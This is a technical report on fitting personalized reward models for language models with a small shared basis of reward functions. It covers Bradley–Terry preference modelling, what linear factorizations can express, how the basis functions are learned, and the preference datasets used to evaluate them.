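# Personalizing a Shared Language Model with a Small Set of Reward Functions

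## Learning rewards from people who disagree

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue a sentence but makes a poor assistant, and to improve it, developers need to know which answers people want. Most people struggle to write down what makes an answer good, but they can readily pick the better of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, relies on such choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

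This procedure usually produces one reward model, and so one assistant, for everyone. Personalization aims to give each user their own reward, which has to be learned from the few choices that one person is likely to make.

### From choices to scores

A reward function takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), higher meaning more preferred. Nobody observes these numbers directly. The data hold only choices, and the usual link between choices and numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their rewards:

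$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and a short answer has reward 1.5 while a long bulleted one has reward 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people choose the short answer 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference enters the formula, so rewards have no natural zero, and rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5.

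To fit the reward function to people's choices, the developer adjusts it until the observed choices become as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. In the sleep example, a person who picks the short answer adds 0.31 to this sum and a person who picks the long one adds 1.31, so each choice of the lower-scored answer pulls the two scores closer together. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early application at OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward function by taking a language model that could already write summaries, adding one linear layer that outputs a single number, and training the whole model on people's choices between pairs of summaries.

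The formula attributes all differences between people's choices to chance. If one user always wants the long answer and another always wants the short one, their pooled data look like the choices of a single user who keeps changing their mind.

### From scores to behaviour

Once the reward function exists, the developer uses it to change the language model. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Simply maximizing the reward works badly. The reward model is at best a stand-in for what people want, as Lambert stresses, and a policy that chases it too hard ends up with high scores and poor answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy, the model from which fine-tuning started:

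$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

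This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives along with the objective itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimized policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by the exponential of the response's reward divided by β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the short and long sleep answers are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability, the optimized policy gives the short answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. Language models have far too many possible responses to do the rescaling exactly, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning.

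### What a single reward does to a divided public

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question with two possible answers, where 51% of the target audience prefer one and 49% the other. A system that does not distinguish between users can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can pick answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

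A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices does not reveal this. A 51% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(51/49), about 0.04. The fit would give the same 0.04 if everyone in the audience were nearly indifferent between the answers, in which case no one would have much to complain about. How often the trained policy gives the popular answer then depends on β, a setting that developers choose for other reasons. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy gives the popular answer 51% of the time with β = 1, which is the randomizing option, and 98% of the time with β = 0.01, which is close to majority rule. Neither setting helps, because pooling the choices discarded the information about who wanted what.

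Barreto and colleagues also cast the problem as a game. A player picks one of two responses, a user then arrives at random, and the player scores if that user prefers the chosen response. The best strategy is always to pick the response with the higher average support. If the player can see the user before picking, the expected score can only stay the same or rise. The case for personalization depends on how much people disagree. In the 51/49 case, if each user's taste is firm, the expected score rises from 51% to 100%. Where everyone agrees, it does not rise, and their analysis implies that a model that distinguishes users will then generally need more data to reach the same accuracy.

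People disagree about how a chatbot should answer many everyday requests. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each respondent saw 20 ordinary chatbot prompts and chose among four responses to each: two that leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension (such as traditional versus secular), a balanced one, and a language model's default answer. In all five countries, the typical respondent was near the middle, but a substantial share clearly leaned towards each extreme.

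People also agree on a lot. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to rate the importance of various properties of an assistant from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread, while value alignment averaged 54 and its ratings varied widely. A useful personal reward would have to keep the many preferences people share and change those on which they differ.

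### Between one model for all and one for each

Training a separate reward model for every user, the opposite extreme to a single shared one, would remove the averaging, but individual users don't supply enough data. Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832 comparisons for the single task of summarizing forum posts, while the median participant in Kirk and colleagues' study supplied 19. Freezing the rest of the network and training only the last linear layer for each person still leaves too many parameters to fit, because that layer can easily have 4,096 of them, the width of the embeddings in several of the experiments discussed later. With only 19 comparisons, there are typically infinitely many settings that reproduce the person's past choices perfectly, and the data don't determine which of them will predict the next choice.

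In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) judge it impractical to gather enough data for each user or to store a separate copy of the model, or even a compact set of adjustments to it, for everyone. An alternative is to sort people into groups by age, country or personality and train a reward model for each group. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object that predefined groups may overlook differences among their members.

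Bose and colleagues take a middle course. They start with a backbone, a pretrained network that all users share and that usually stays frozen, to turn each prompt and response into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A small set of reward functions, called a reward basis, takes the embedding as input and is learned from many people's choices together. Each user then receives only a few weights, which set how much each basis function counts for them. A new user's weights are learned from a few comparisons while everything else stays fixed.

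Barreto and colleagues independently proposed the same architecture in the same year. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) states that estimating a few coefficients per user is simpler and takes less data than learning a reward model for each user. Whether a few coefficients are enough to describe a person depends heavily on whose choices one looks at.

### Whose choices

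Most of the evidence comes from four collections of preferences. In each, both the number of people and the number of choices per person matter, and one cannot fully make up for the other. Barreto and colleagues bounded how far a reward model's error on the training data can differ from its error on the wider population. With a fixed number of raters, collecting more comparisons from each cannot reduce this bound to zero. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when a rater is drawn anew for each comparison. But checking whether a model has captured one person's preferences takes many choices from that person.

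Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries and included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, but the full sample still leans White, Western and educated. Participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from the model they had liked best, and these two answers tended to be similar.

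Researchers who need pairs must derive them from PRISM's ratings, so the amount of data per person varies from study to study. The median of 19 refers to turns in which a participant judged a set of responses. Bose and colleagues used fewer than four examples per user for fitting. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) had a median of 15 pairs per user for testing alone.

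Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released separately from their survey, has much more data per person. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator picks one response out of four, which yields three pairs. The 200 English-language users whom Eldagla and colleagues selected had a median of 225 pairs each.

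PRISM and Community Alignment also differ in how they generated the answers that participants judged. Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model produces four answers independently, the answers tend to express the same values. Averaged across the 21 models they tested, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one answer leaning towards traditional values. Without such an answer to choose, a user with traditional values cannot reveal that preference, and a reward basis cannot learn it from their choices. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore asked a single model to write several different answers at once. In their tests, this kind of prompting raised the figure to 60%. PRISM sampled its answers independently, so its ratings may miss some of the disagreement among its participants.

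Stiennon and colleagues collected the Reddit TL;DR comparisons by having labelers read a forum post and choose the better of two short summaries. The released data include a code for each worker, so Bose and colleagues could treat the workers as users. After dropping anyone with fewer than 50 annotations, they had 40 people with about 4,000 labeled pairs each. That makes some 160,000 pairs, well above the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues report, so the two counts must come from different versions of the data. No other dataset of real people discussed here has as much data per person. But it is an odd choice for studying personal taste, because Stiennon and colleagues trained the labelers to apply a common standard and monitored them for agreement. The labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

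PersonalLLM uses simulated users instead of human respondents. Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, obtained eight answers to each from leading models of the time, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user's reward for an answer is a weighted average of its ten scores. The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. A low value of the distribution's parameter makes each user nearly copy one reward model, while a higher value makes the users more alike. Researchers can generate unlimited users and comparisons, and they know each user's true reward exactly. But every user is by construction a mixture of a few fixed reward functions, which is the same assumption people make about real users when they use a reward basis. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated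 users closely resemble real ones.

To test on new users, Bose and colleagues split the users in three of the collections into "seen" and "unseen" groups, and learned the basis using only the seen users' choices.

| Collection | Who chose | Seen users (examples each) | Unseen users (examples each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Crowdworkers born in 75 countries | 643 (3.84 on average) | 643 (3.87 on average) |
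| Reddit TL;DR | Labelers trained to a common standard | 20 (100 or 150) | 20 (50) |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated mixtures of ten reward models | 1,000 (45) | 1,000 (9) |

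## What a reward basis can and cannot express

Serving new users from a reward basis learned on other people assumes that a few weights can describe each new user's preferences. For some users no weights can, however many questions they answer, because the form of the model rules out their preferences. We need to write the model down exactly to see whose preferences it rules out.

### The factorization

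Write e(x, y) for the backbone's embedding of a prompt x and a response y, a vector of d numbers. The reward basis is a matrix V with d rows and K columns, and the weights of user u form a vector w_u of K numbers. The user's reward for the response is

$$r_u(x,y) \;=\; e(x,y)^\top V\, w_u \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\big(e(x,y)^\top V_k\big)$$

where V_k is the k-th column of V. Each column defines one basis function. It scores a response by multiplying every number in the embedding by the matching number in the column and adding up the products. The user weights then mix the K scores into one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that user u prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(Δᵀ V w_u), where Δ = e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂) is the difference between the two embeddings.

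The product V w_u is a vector of d numbers, called the user's reward direction. A separate linear reward model for each user could have any direction in the d-dimensional space. The factorization allows only linear combinations of the K columns of V, which leaves far fewer parameters to fit. With d = 4,096, separate linear models for a thousand users have about 4.1 million parameters. A basis of ten functions has 40,960, plus 10,000 user weights, and each new user adds ten more weights.

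Bose and colleagues use this linear form in their experiments, but they also describe versions that put a small neural network on top of the embedding or adjust the earlier layers of the backbone. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) retrain a whole 0.6-billion-parameter backbone together with the basis. These versions compute the K scores differently, but each user's reward is still a weighted sum of those scores.

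### The ancestor: collaborative ranking

The idea comes from recommender systems, where viewers' scores for films can be arranged in a table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Most cells are empty. If each score is a weighted sum of the film's humour and suspense, with weights that depend only on the viewer, then every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, and the table has rank at most 2 however many viewers it covers. A few known scores per viewer can then be enough to fill in the rest.

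Collaborative ranking does the same when viewers only say which of two films they prefer. In *Preference Completion*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) look for a low-rank table in which the preferred item of each pair has the higher score. In this report's notation, the table is a product WR, where W holds K weights for each user and R holds K scores for each item. Their intuition is that people judge all items by the same few features.

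They also worked out how much data this takes if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons are spread fairly evenly over users and items. For a table of rank K with N users and M items, about K(1 + M/N) comparisons per user are necessary and sufficient, up to constant and logarithmic factors. When there are as many users as items, the requirement per user grows with the rank but hardly at all with the number of items. Modelling each user separately would take on the order of K·M·log M comparisons per user. *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2014) similarly found that learning such a table from pairwise choices gives results very close to those known for numerical ratings.

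For a language model, an item is a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many of these to list in a table. Bose and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a length of 2,048 tokens, that number has more than 9,000 digits. They therefore replace the table R with a function that computes an item's K scores from its embedding. This function can score a response that nobody has judged, whereas a new film has no scores until somebody compares it with another. However, the scores have to be linear functions of the embedding, while a film table can hold any K scores for each item.

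### Span, cone and convex hull

The rewards a basis can produce depend on the weights the developer permits. For example, two basis functions with perpendicular directions e₁ and e₂ of equal length can be drawn as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a plane.

| Set | Permitted weights | What e₁ and e₂ can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Span | Any numbers | The whole plane |
| Cone | Zero or positive | The quarter of the plane between e₁ and e₂ |
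| Convex hull | Zero or positive, summing to one | The line segment from e₁ to e₂ |

Bose et al. and Lee et al. restrict users to the convex hull of the basis functions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and Eldagla et al. allow any weights, so their users can be anywhere in the span. PersonalLLM's simulated users all lie inside the hull of its ten reward models, so a method restricted to the hull loses little there, provided it learns the right functions.

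Moving from the cone to the hull limits how strong a user's preferences can be, but not which responses the user can prefer. Multiplying all of a user's weights by the same positive number never changes which of two responses has the higher reward. Any user in the cone, other than one with no preferences at all, therefore has a counterpart in the hull who prefers the same responses, and the two have the same held-out accuracy. Suppose a user's true reward is three times e₁, and two responses differ by 1 in their e₁ score. The user picks the higher-scored response 95% of the time, but the closest the hull can come is 73%. Preference strength also matters when the reward is used to steer a language model, because the result depends on the size of the reward relative to the penalty β.

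### A user with the opposite taste

Going from the span to the cone is more serious because it can lead to wrong choices. Suppose e₁ rewards brevity, e₂ rewards warmth, and a user likes long answers and doesn't care about warmth. The weights (−1, 0) reproduce this user's reward exactly, so it lies in the span. But it lies outside the cone and the hull, because no combination of e₁ and e₂ with nonnegative weights rewards length.

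If the differences between responses are spread evenly in all directions of the plane, a mixture whose reward direction is θ degrees from the user's agrees with the user on a share 1 − θ/180 of comparisons. Putting all the weight on brevity gives an angle of 180 degrees and 0% agreement. An equal mixture of brevity and warmth gives 135 degrees and 25%. Putting all the weight on warmth gives 90 degrees and 50%, which is the best any permitted mixture can do and the same as chance.

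Real responses may not be spread so evenly. If longer answers also tend to be warmer, a model that wrongly attributes a preference for warmth to this user will still often pick the right answer. With normally distributed differences and a correlation of −0.5 between brevity and warmth, it would be right 67% of the time. It would fail whenever the longer answer is the less warm one.

Adding −e₁ to the basis as a third function fixes the problem, since the user can now put all their weight on it. Eldagla and colleagues note that for any single direction v, one column with signed weights produces the same rewards as the two columns v and −v with non-negative weights. (If the weights must also sum to one, the pair still covers both directions, but only up to the magnitude of v.) A single third function at (−1, −1), instead of the negatives of both e₁ and e₂, would let non-negative weights reach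 every direction in the plane. The user who likes length would put equal weight on that function and on e₂, so the two warmth terms cancel.

Restricting weights to be non-negative need not exclude any user, as long as training puts the opposing reward functions into the basis. Training favors this only if some of the seen users have the opposing taste. If all of them like brevity to some degree, a basis with non-negative weights may contain nothing that rewards length, and an unseen user who wants long answers gets a poor fit. Allowing negative weights would cover this user without changing the basis.

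However, signed weights can also represent users who are unlikely to exist. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, modelled how 15 people wanted a simulated car to drive, using features such as staying in lane and avoiding collisions. They defined each feature so that more of it is better, and required non-negative weights to narrow the search. This constraint makes sense for avoiding collisions, since nobody wants one. For a chatbot, a non-negative weight suits factual accuracy better than brevity, and a learned basis function may well mix the two.

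### One subspace, many bases

Even a perfect fit does not settle which basis functions are the right ones. Take any K-by-K matrix R that has an inverse, replace V by VR and replace every user's weights w by R⁻¹w. The product is unchanged:

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w) = Vw$$

Every user's reward direction stays the same, so every prediction does too. The choices can identify the subspace that the columns span and each user's reward within it, but not the individual columns.

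In the example, one could replace brevity and warmth by e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, which reward brief, warm answers and brief, cold answers. The weights of the user who likes length would then change from (−1, 0) to (−½, −½). In the old basis this person dislikes brevity and is indifferent to warmth, while in the new one they dislike two kinds of brief answer equally. Both descriptions fit every possible choice equally well. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of R can therefore make a column look as similar or dissimilar to a named concept as one likes, without changing any prediction.

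Constraints on the weights reduce this freedom. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* penalizes the length of the weight vectors, mainly to stop either factor from growing very large during training. The penalty discourages arbitrary rescaling, but rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, so rotated bases remain equally good.

Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one rules out many more alternative bases, since every user must still lie in the hull of the new columns. Eldagla and colleagues therefore count the loss of identifiability as a drawback of dropping this requirement. But the requirement alone does not make the basis unique. Suppose every user puts between 30% and 70% of their weight on brevity and the rest on warmth. Two blended functions, one with 70% brevity and 30% warmth and the other the reverse, would cover all these users just as well. So would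 two functions further apart than the original ones. To single out one basis, the developer has to add another rule, such as choosing the smallest hull that contains every user.

When weights can be negative, a common rule is to take the direction along which users differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. These principal components are usually well defined, but they depend on which users are in the sample and may not match any taste a person would recognize.

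Names for basis functions therefore need separate evidence. Lee and colleagues describe theirs as styles such as conciseness, formality or empathy. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used GPT-4 to propose labels like "Informal vs. Formal" from the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component. Several labels matched the attributes the researchers had used to build their simulated users. This match supports those labels, but the check was possible only because the researchers already knew the attributes.

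Comparing a direction with a library of named concepts can mislead, because a concept's direction can depend on which model wrote the example texts, and two concepts can have nearly the same direction. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for the same six concepts from identical prompts, then computed a direction for each concept from the embeddings of each model's texts. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and negative for directions more than 90 degrees apart. The two models' directions had a cosine of 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition. In a separate library of eleven concepts, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98.

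### What rank trades off

The rank K limits how many independent ways users' rewards can differ. With signed weights and K = 1, users can differ only in how strongly they favour or oppose a single quality. If the weights must sum to one, users can differ in only K − 1 independent ways, so with K = 1 they all get the same reward. A higher rank can describe a more varied population, but each additional function adds thousands of parameters to learn from the seen users and one more weight to estimate for every new user.

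Individual users rarely answer enough comparisons to determine many weights. Bose and colleagues had about four comparisons for each PRISM user, which constrain at most four combinations of that user's weights. If there are ten weights and they are otherwise unconstrained, they can change in at least six independent ways without affecting the four fitted predictions. The developer's choice of penalty or default then determines what the comparisons do not. Bose and colleagues used accuracy on validation data to choose the number of reward functions, from 2 up to 50.

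In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, with 40 answers from each new user, predictions on PRISM improved up to about six reward functions and only slightly beyond that. A simple decomposition of the training table showed a bend at about the same number, which suggests a way to choose K with little computation. But most of the judgments in that experiment came from language models simulating PRISM participants, because the original participants had not judged the same responses. The number six may reflect how many ways the simulated participants differed, and real people could differ in more or fewer ways.

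A low rank protects against overfitting, but so can a penalty on large reward directions. When Eldagla and colleagues ran Bose and colleagues' released code on Community Alignment, the model predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, and its held-out accuracy fell as the rank rose. Their own version, which includes such a penalty, predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones, and its held-out accuracy hardly varied with the rank. With a strong enough penalty, extra columns seem to do little harm, though whether they help depends on how much people's choices really vary.

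### What linearity leaves out

Some preferences cannot be expressed at any rank. For example, a user may want short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones. Suppose the embedding has one coordinate for the type of question and another for the brevity of the answer. Both responses in a comparison answer the same question, so the first coordinate cancels in the difference Δ. This leaves only brevity, which has the same weight for every prompt. If half the questions are of each type, the model predicts the user's choice correctly half the time, whatever the weight.

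The difficulty disappears if the embedding has another coordinate that equals brevity for factual questions and minus brevity for personal ones. A single weight on that coordinate then describes the user exactly. A backbone can compute such combinations because it processes the prompt and response together. Its embedding probably includes those that help predict most people's preferences, since embeddings can come from an existing reward model, as in the work of Bose and colleagues. There is less reason to expect it to include a combination that matters to only a few people.

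A developer can also make the basis functions depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that one variant of PAL, an earlier personalization method, does this while keeping the same overall form. Each of its basis functions combines a part computed from the prompt with a part computed from the response. A basis function can then reward different things for different prompts, but each user's weights stay the same across prompts. Lee and colleagues leave to future work weights that adapt to the prompt and weights that follow a user's changing preferences.

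Preferences for a middle amount raise a similar problem. One of the driving features that Katz and colleagues used is −(v − 1)², which is highest when the car's speed v is 1. Its weight can express how much a driver cares about going at that speed, but not a preference for going slower. Two features, v and v², would cover every preferred speed s, because −(v − s)² equals −v² + 2sv minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect comparisons. The reward is still linear in the features, but v² needs a negative weight.

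Katz and colleagues tested what their four hand-written driving features were missing by adding another feature, computed by a small neural network trained on each person's choices. Prediction on new comparisons improved by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 people. The exception was the person whose choices the original features already predicted best. The size of the gain does not carry over to language models, because an embedding with thousands of coordinates probably leaves out much less than four driving features do. The method also needs 100 comparisons from each person, 70 for training and 30 for validation.

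Adding the right column to V lets it express a user's reward that is linear in the embedding but outside the current span. If the reward is not linear in the embedding, V cannot express it even with as many columns as the embedding has coordinates, and the developer has to change the features.

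## Where the basis functions come from

A developer has to fix the reward basis before the first new user arrives. They can name the objectives in advance, extract directions from a pool of comparisons, learn the basis together with the weights of the users in the training data, or have users share part of an update to the network's parameters. Each approach needs different data and makes different assumptions about the people who will use the model.

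### Objectives named in advance

The simplest approach is to list qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity and obtain a reward function for each. The developer can have annotators rate responses on each quality separately and train one reward model per quality, or use existing reward models. According to Bose and colleagues, research on balancing several objectives usually assumes that the reward functions are known and that someone supplies the weights.

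The main advantage is that every weight has a meaning. A user who wants shorter answers can raise the weight on brevity by hand, and a developer can keep the weight on harmlessness the same for everyone. A developer could also estimate the weights from comparisons, as with any other basis, which would answer Bose and colleagues' objection that people find it hard to say what weights they want.

The ratings are harder to get. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that detailed human ratings are expensive and that ratings generated by GPT models can introduce biases.

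A long list of concept names may also describe only a few distinct qualities. Eldagla and colleagues checked their library of eleven concepts for this by computing its effective rank, which is eleven if the concepts' directions are all perpendicular and one if they are all the same. The effective rank was 3.48 for the whole library and only 1.54 for the five concepts concerned with general quality. After the researchers removed most of these five and added six stylistic concepts, the resulting twelve concepts had an effective rank of 5.19.

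Such a check can reveal duplicates, but not a missing quality. If the list contains helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, a user who likes to be asked a question in return has no weight to raise for that preference. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) offers a partial remedy by deriving written principles from people's recorded choices. These principles can cover qualities the designers did not think of, provided that those qualities influenced the choices.

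### Directions extracted from pooled comparisons

Luo and colleagues dispense with names and separate ratings altogether. Their Decomposed Reward Models need only ordinary comparisons, in which somebody chose one response over another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the prompt through a frozen backbone with the chosen response and again with the rejected one, and subtract the second embedding from the first. Each comparison yields one difference vector z.
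2. Center the vectors by subtracting their average from each.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most.
4. Use each of the leading directions as a basis function.

The researchers applied this to about 550,000 comparisons, some labeled by people and some by GPT. A backbone with 2,048-dimensional embeddings gives 2,048 directions, and the researchers used the first 100 in their tests. PCA does not determine which end of a direction is preferred, so both a direction and its opposite have to be considered.

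The procedure needs no user identities because it represents each comparison only as a difference vector. A developer can therefore use large datasets that do not record who made which choice. But without identities, the developer cannot tell from a component's size how much people disagree about it.

For example, suppose that responses differ independently in brevity, spelling and warmth. Everyone prefers brevity, and the chosen answer is shorter by 1 unit in half the pairs and by 9 units in the other half, which gives a variance of 16. Nobody cares about British or American spelling, so the difference between the chosen and rejected answers is +3 or −3 at random, with a variance of 9. Half the users prefer warmer answers and half prefer cooler ones, but the answers in each pair differ in warmth by only 1 unit, so the variance is 1. PCA therefore ranks brevity first, spelling second and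 warmth last, although warmth is the only quality on which these users need different rewards.

People's choices have little influence on the components. Reversing a choice turns z into −z, which doesn't change its contribution to the variance around zero. Without centering, PCA would therefore find the same directions even if every choice had been random. Centering makes the choices matter, but only through the average difference vector it subtracts. The components mostly describe how the two responses in a pair tend to differ.

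Luo and colleagues justify the use of PCA by relating it to the Bradley–Terry model. They start from the average log-likelihood of the choices, subtract a penalty λ‖w‖² on the reward direction w, and approximate 1 − σ(t) near zero by ½ + ct. For centered differences with covariance matrix Σ, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\, w$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a principal component, which is an eigenvector of Σ, but it requires a negative eigenvalue because λ is positive and c is −¼ (σ has slope ¼ at zero). A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0, which means that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to centered differences finds no preference. Luo and colleagues call the connection to principal components approximate, but with the sign corrected it gives no support to the method, which has to be judged by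 its results.

The results are good on the tests the researchers chose. One test used comparisons about five qualities: user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigor and humor. For each quality, they took five comparisons, gave more weight to the components that predicted them well, and tested the mixture on the remaining comparisons. The table shows average accuracy for two backbones, both existing reward models. There are two versions of the random directions, and the table shows the better one for each backbone.

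| Reward functions | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One trained on the pooled comparisons | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, weighted | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, weighted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

With the smaller backbone, random directions account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, so much of the improvement comes from having many directions to choose from, regardless of which directions they are. With the larger backbone, random directions account for only 3.1 of the 8.7 points, so the principal components contribute more.

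Each "user" in this test is a quality, represented by comparisons that annotators had assigned to it. A person who cares about humor in some answers and rigor in others is harder to fit from five choices. The test shows that the components can be combined to favor a named quality, but not that they capture the ways real people disagree.

Another way to use pooled comparisons is to train several reward functions at once and let them specialize. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study models in which several linear reward functions, called experts, are trained on top of a frozen backbone. A small network, the router, weights each expert according to the prompt. Under the usual training objective, the router weights all experts nearly equally and the experts score responses similarly. The researchers added terms to the objective that favor using few experts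 per prompt, using all experts equally often overall, and keeping the experts' scores uncorrelated.

They tried this on questions from four subject areas without giving the model the subject labels. Among the 50 prompts on which each expert had the most weight, the share from that expert's main subject rose from 60.8% to 84.8%, while accuracy in predicting choices fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. The specialized experts were also easier to adapt. On the benchmark that Luo and colleagues used, retraining the router on 50 examples raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for experts trained without the extra terms.

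These experts specialize in subjects such as cooking or fiction. This helps capture preferences that vary with the question, which fixed user weights on a linear basis may miss. But two people who ask the same cooking question get the same mixture of experts until the developer adapts the router to each of them, and training on pooled data doesn't produce experts specifically for the ways they disagree.

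### Learning the basis and the weights together

If the data record who made each choice, the developer can look for directions along which people differ. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, learns the basis and all the seen users' weights from the same objective:

$$\min_{V,\,\{w_u\}} \;\sum_{u}\; \frac{1}{|D_u|} \sum_{\Delta \in D_u} -\log \sigma\big(\Delta^\top V w_u\big)$$

Here D_u is the set of user u's comparisons, and Δ is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The inner sum is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Dividing it by the user's number of comparisons gives every user the same influence on the basis. Otherwise, a user with 200 comparisons would count fifty times as much as a user with four.

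To keep each user's weights positive and make them sum to one, the method computes them with a softmax:

$$w_{u,k} = \frac{\exp(a_{u,k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a_{u,j})}$$

Training adjusts the numbers a, which can take any value. A weight can get very close to zero but never quite reach it.

Suppose two users judge the same pair of answers, and one picks the short answer while the other picks the long one. A pooled fit, which learns a single reward function, does best by scoring the answers equally, which gives each user a loss of 0.69. Under this objective with two basis functions, one function can score the short answer 2 points higher and the other can score it 2 points lower. If each user puts nearly all their weight on the function that matches their choice, the loss falls to about 0.13 each. Training can therefore reduce the loss by learning opposing basis functions, but not when the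 choices are anonymous.

One such pair is weak evidence, since people also make inconsistent choices. But if a user repeatedly picks the short answer, and other users do the same, a single basis function can lower the loss on all of those choices. Joint learning therefore assumes that each person's taste is fairly stable and that several seen users share the preferences the basis is supposed to capture.

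The objective is hard to minimize jointly because it contains the product of two unknowns, V and w_u. With either one fixed, finding the other is a form of logistic regression, which is much easier. The code that Bose and colleagues released alternates between the two. Eldagla and colleagues optimized everything at once in their own variant and found that the random starting point alone could shift validation accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The penalty settings they wanted to compare differed in accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so they had to give every run the same starting point.

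Computing the K scores with a linear layer on the frozen embedding takes the least computation. As alternatives, Bose and colleagues suggest a small neural network on top of the embedding and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) of the backbone's earlier layers. LoRA freezes a layer's large weight matrix, adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it, and trains only those two. Both alternatives can capture preferences that are not linear in the original embedding, but they have more shared parameters, which must be learned from the seen users' data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* and Barreto and colleagues also learn the basis and the weights jointly, and Lee and colleagues add a network that computes a new user's weights directly from that user's comparisons.

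Bose and colleagues choose the rank by validation accuracy, which favors the rank that works best on average. If an additional function would help 1% of users a great deal but make predictions slightly worse for the others, this method would probably leave it out.

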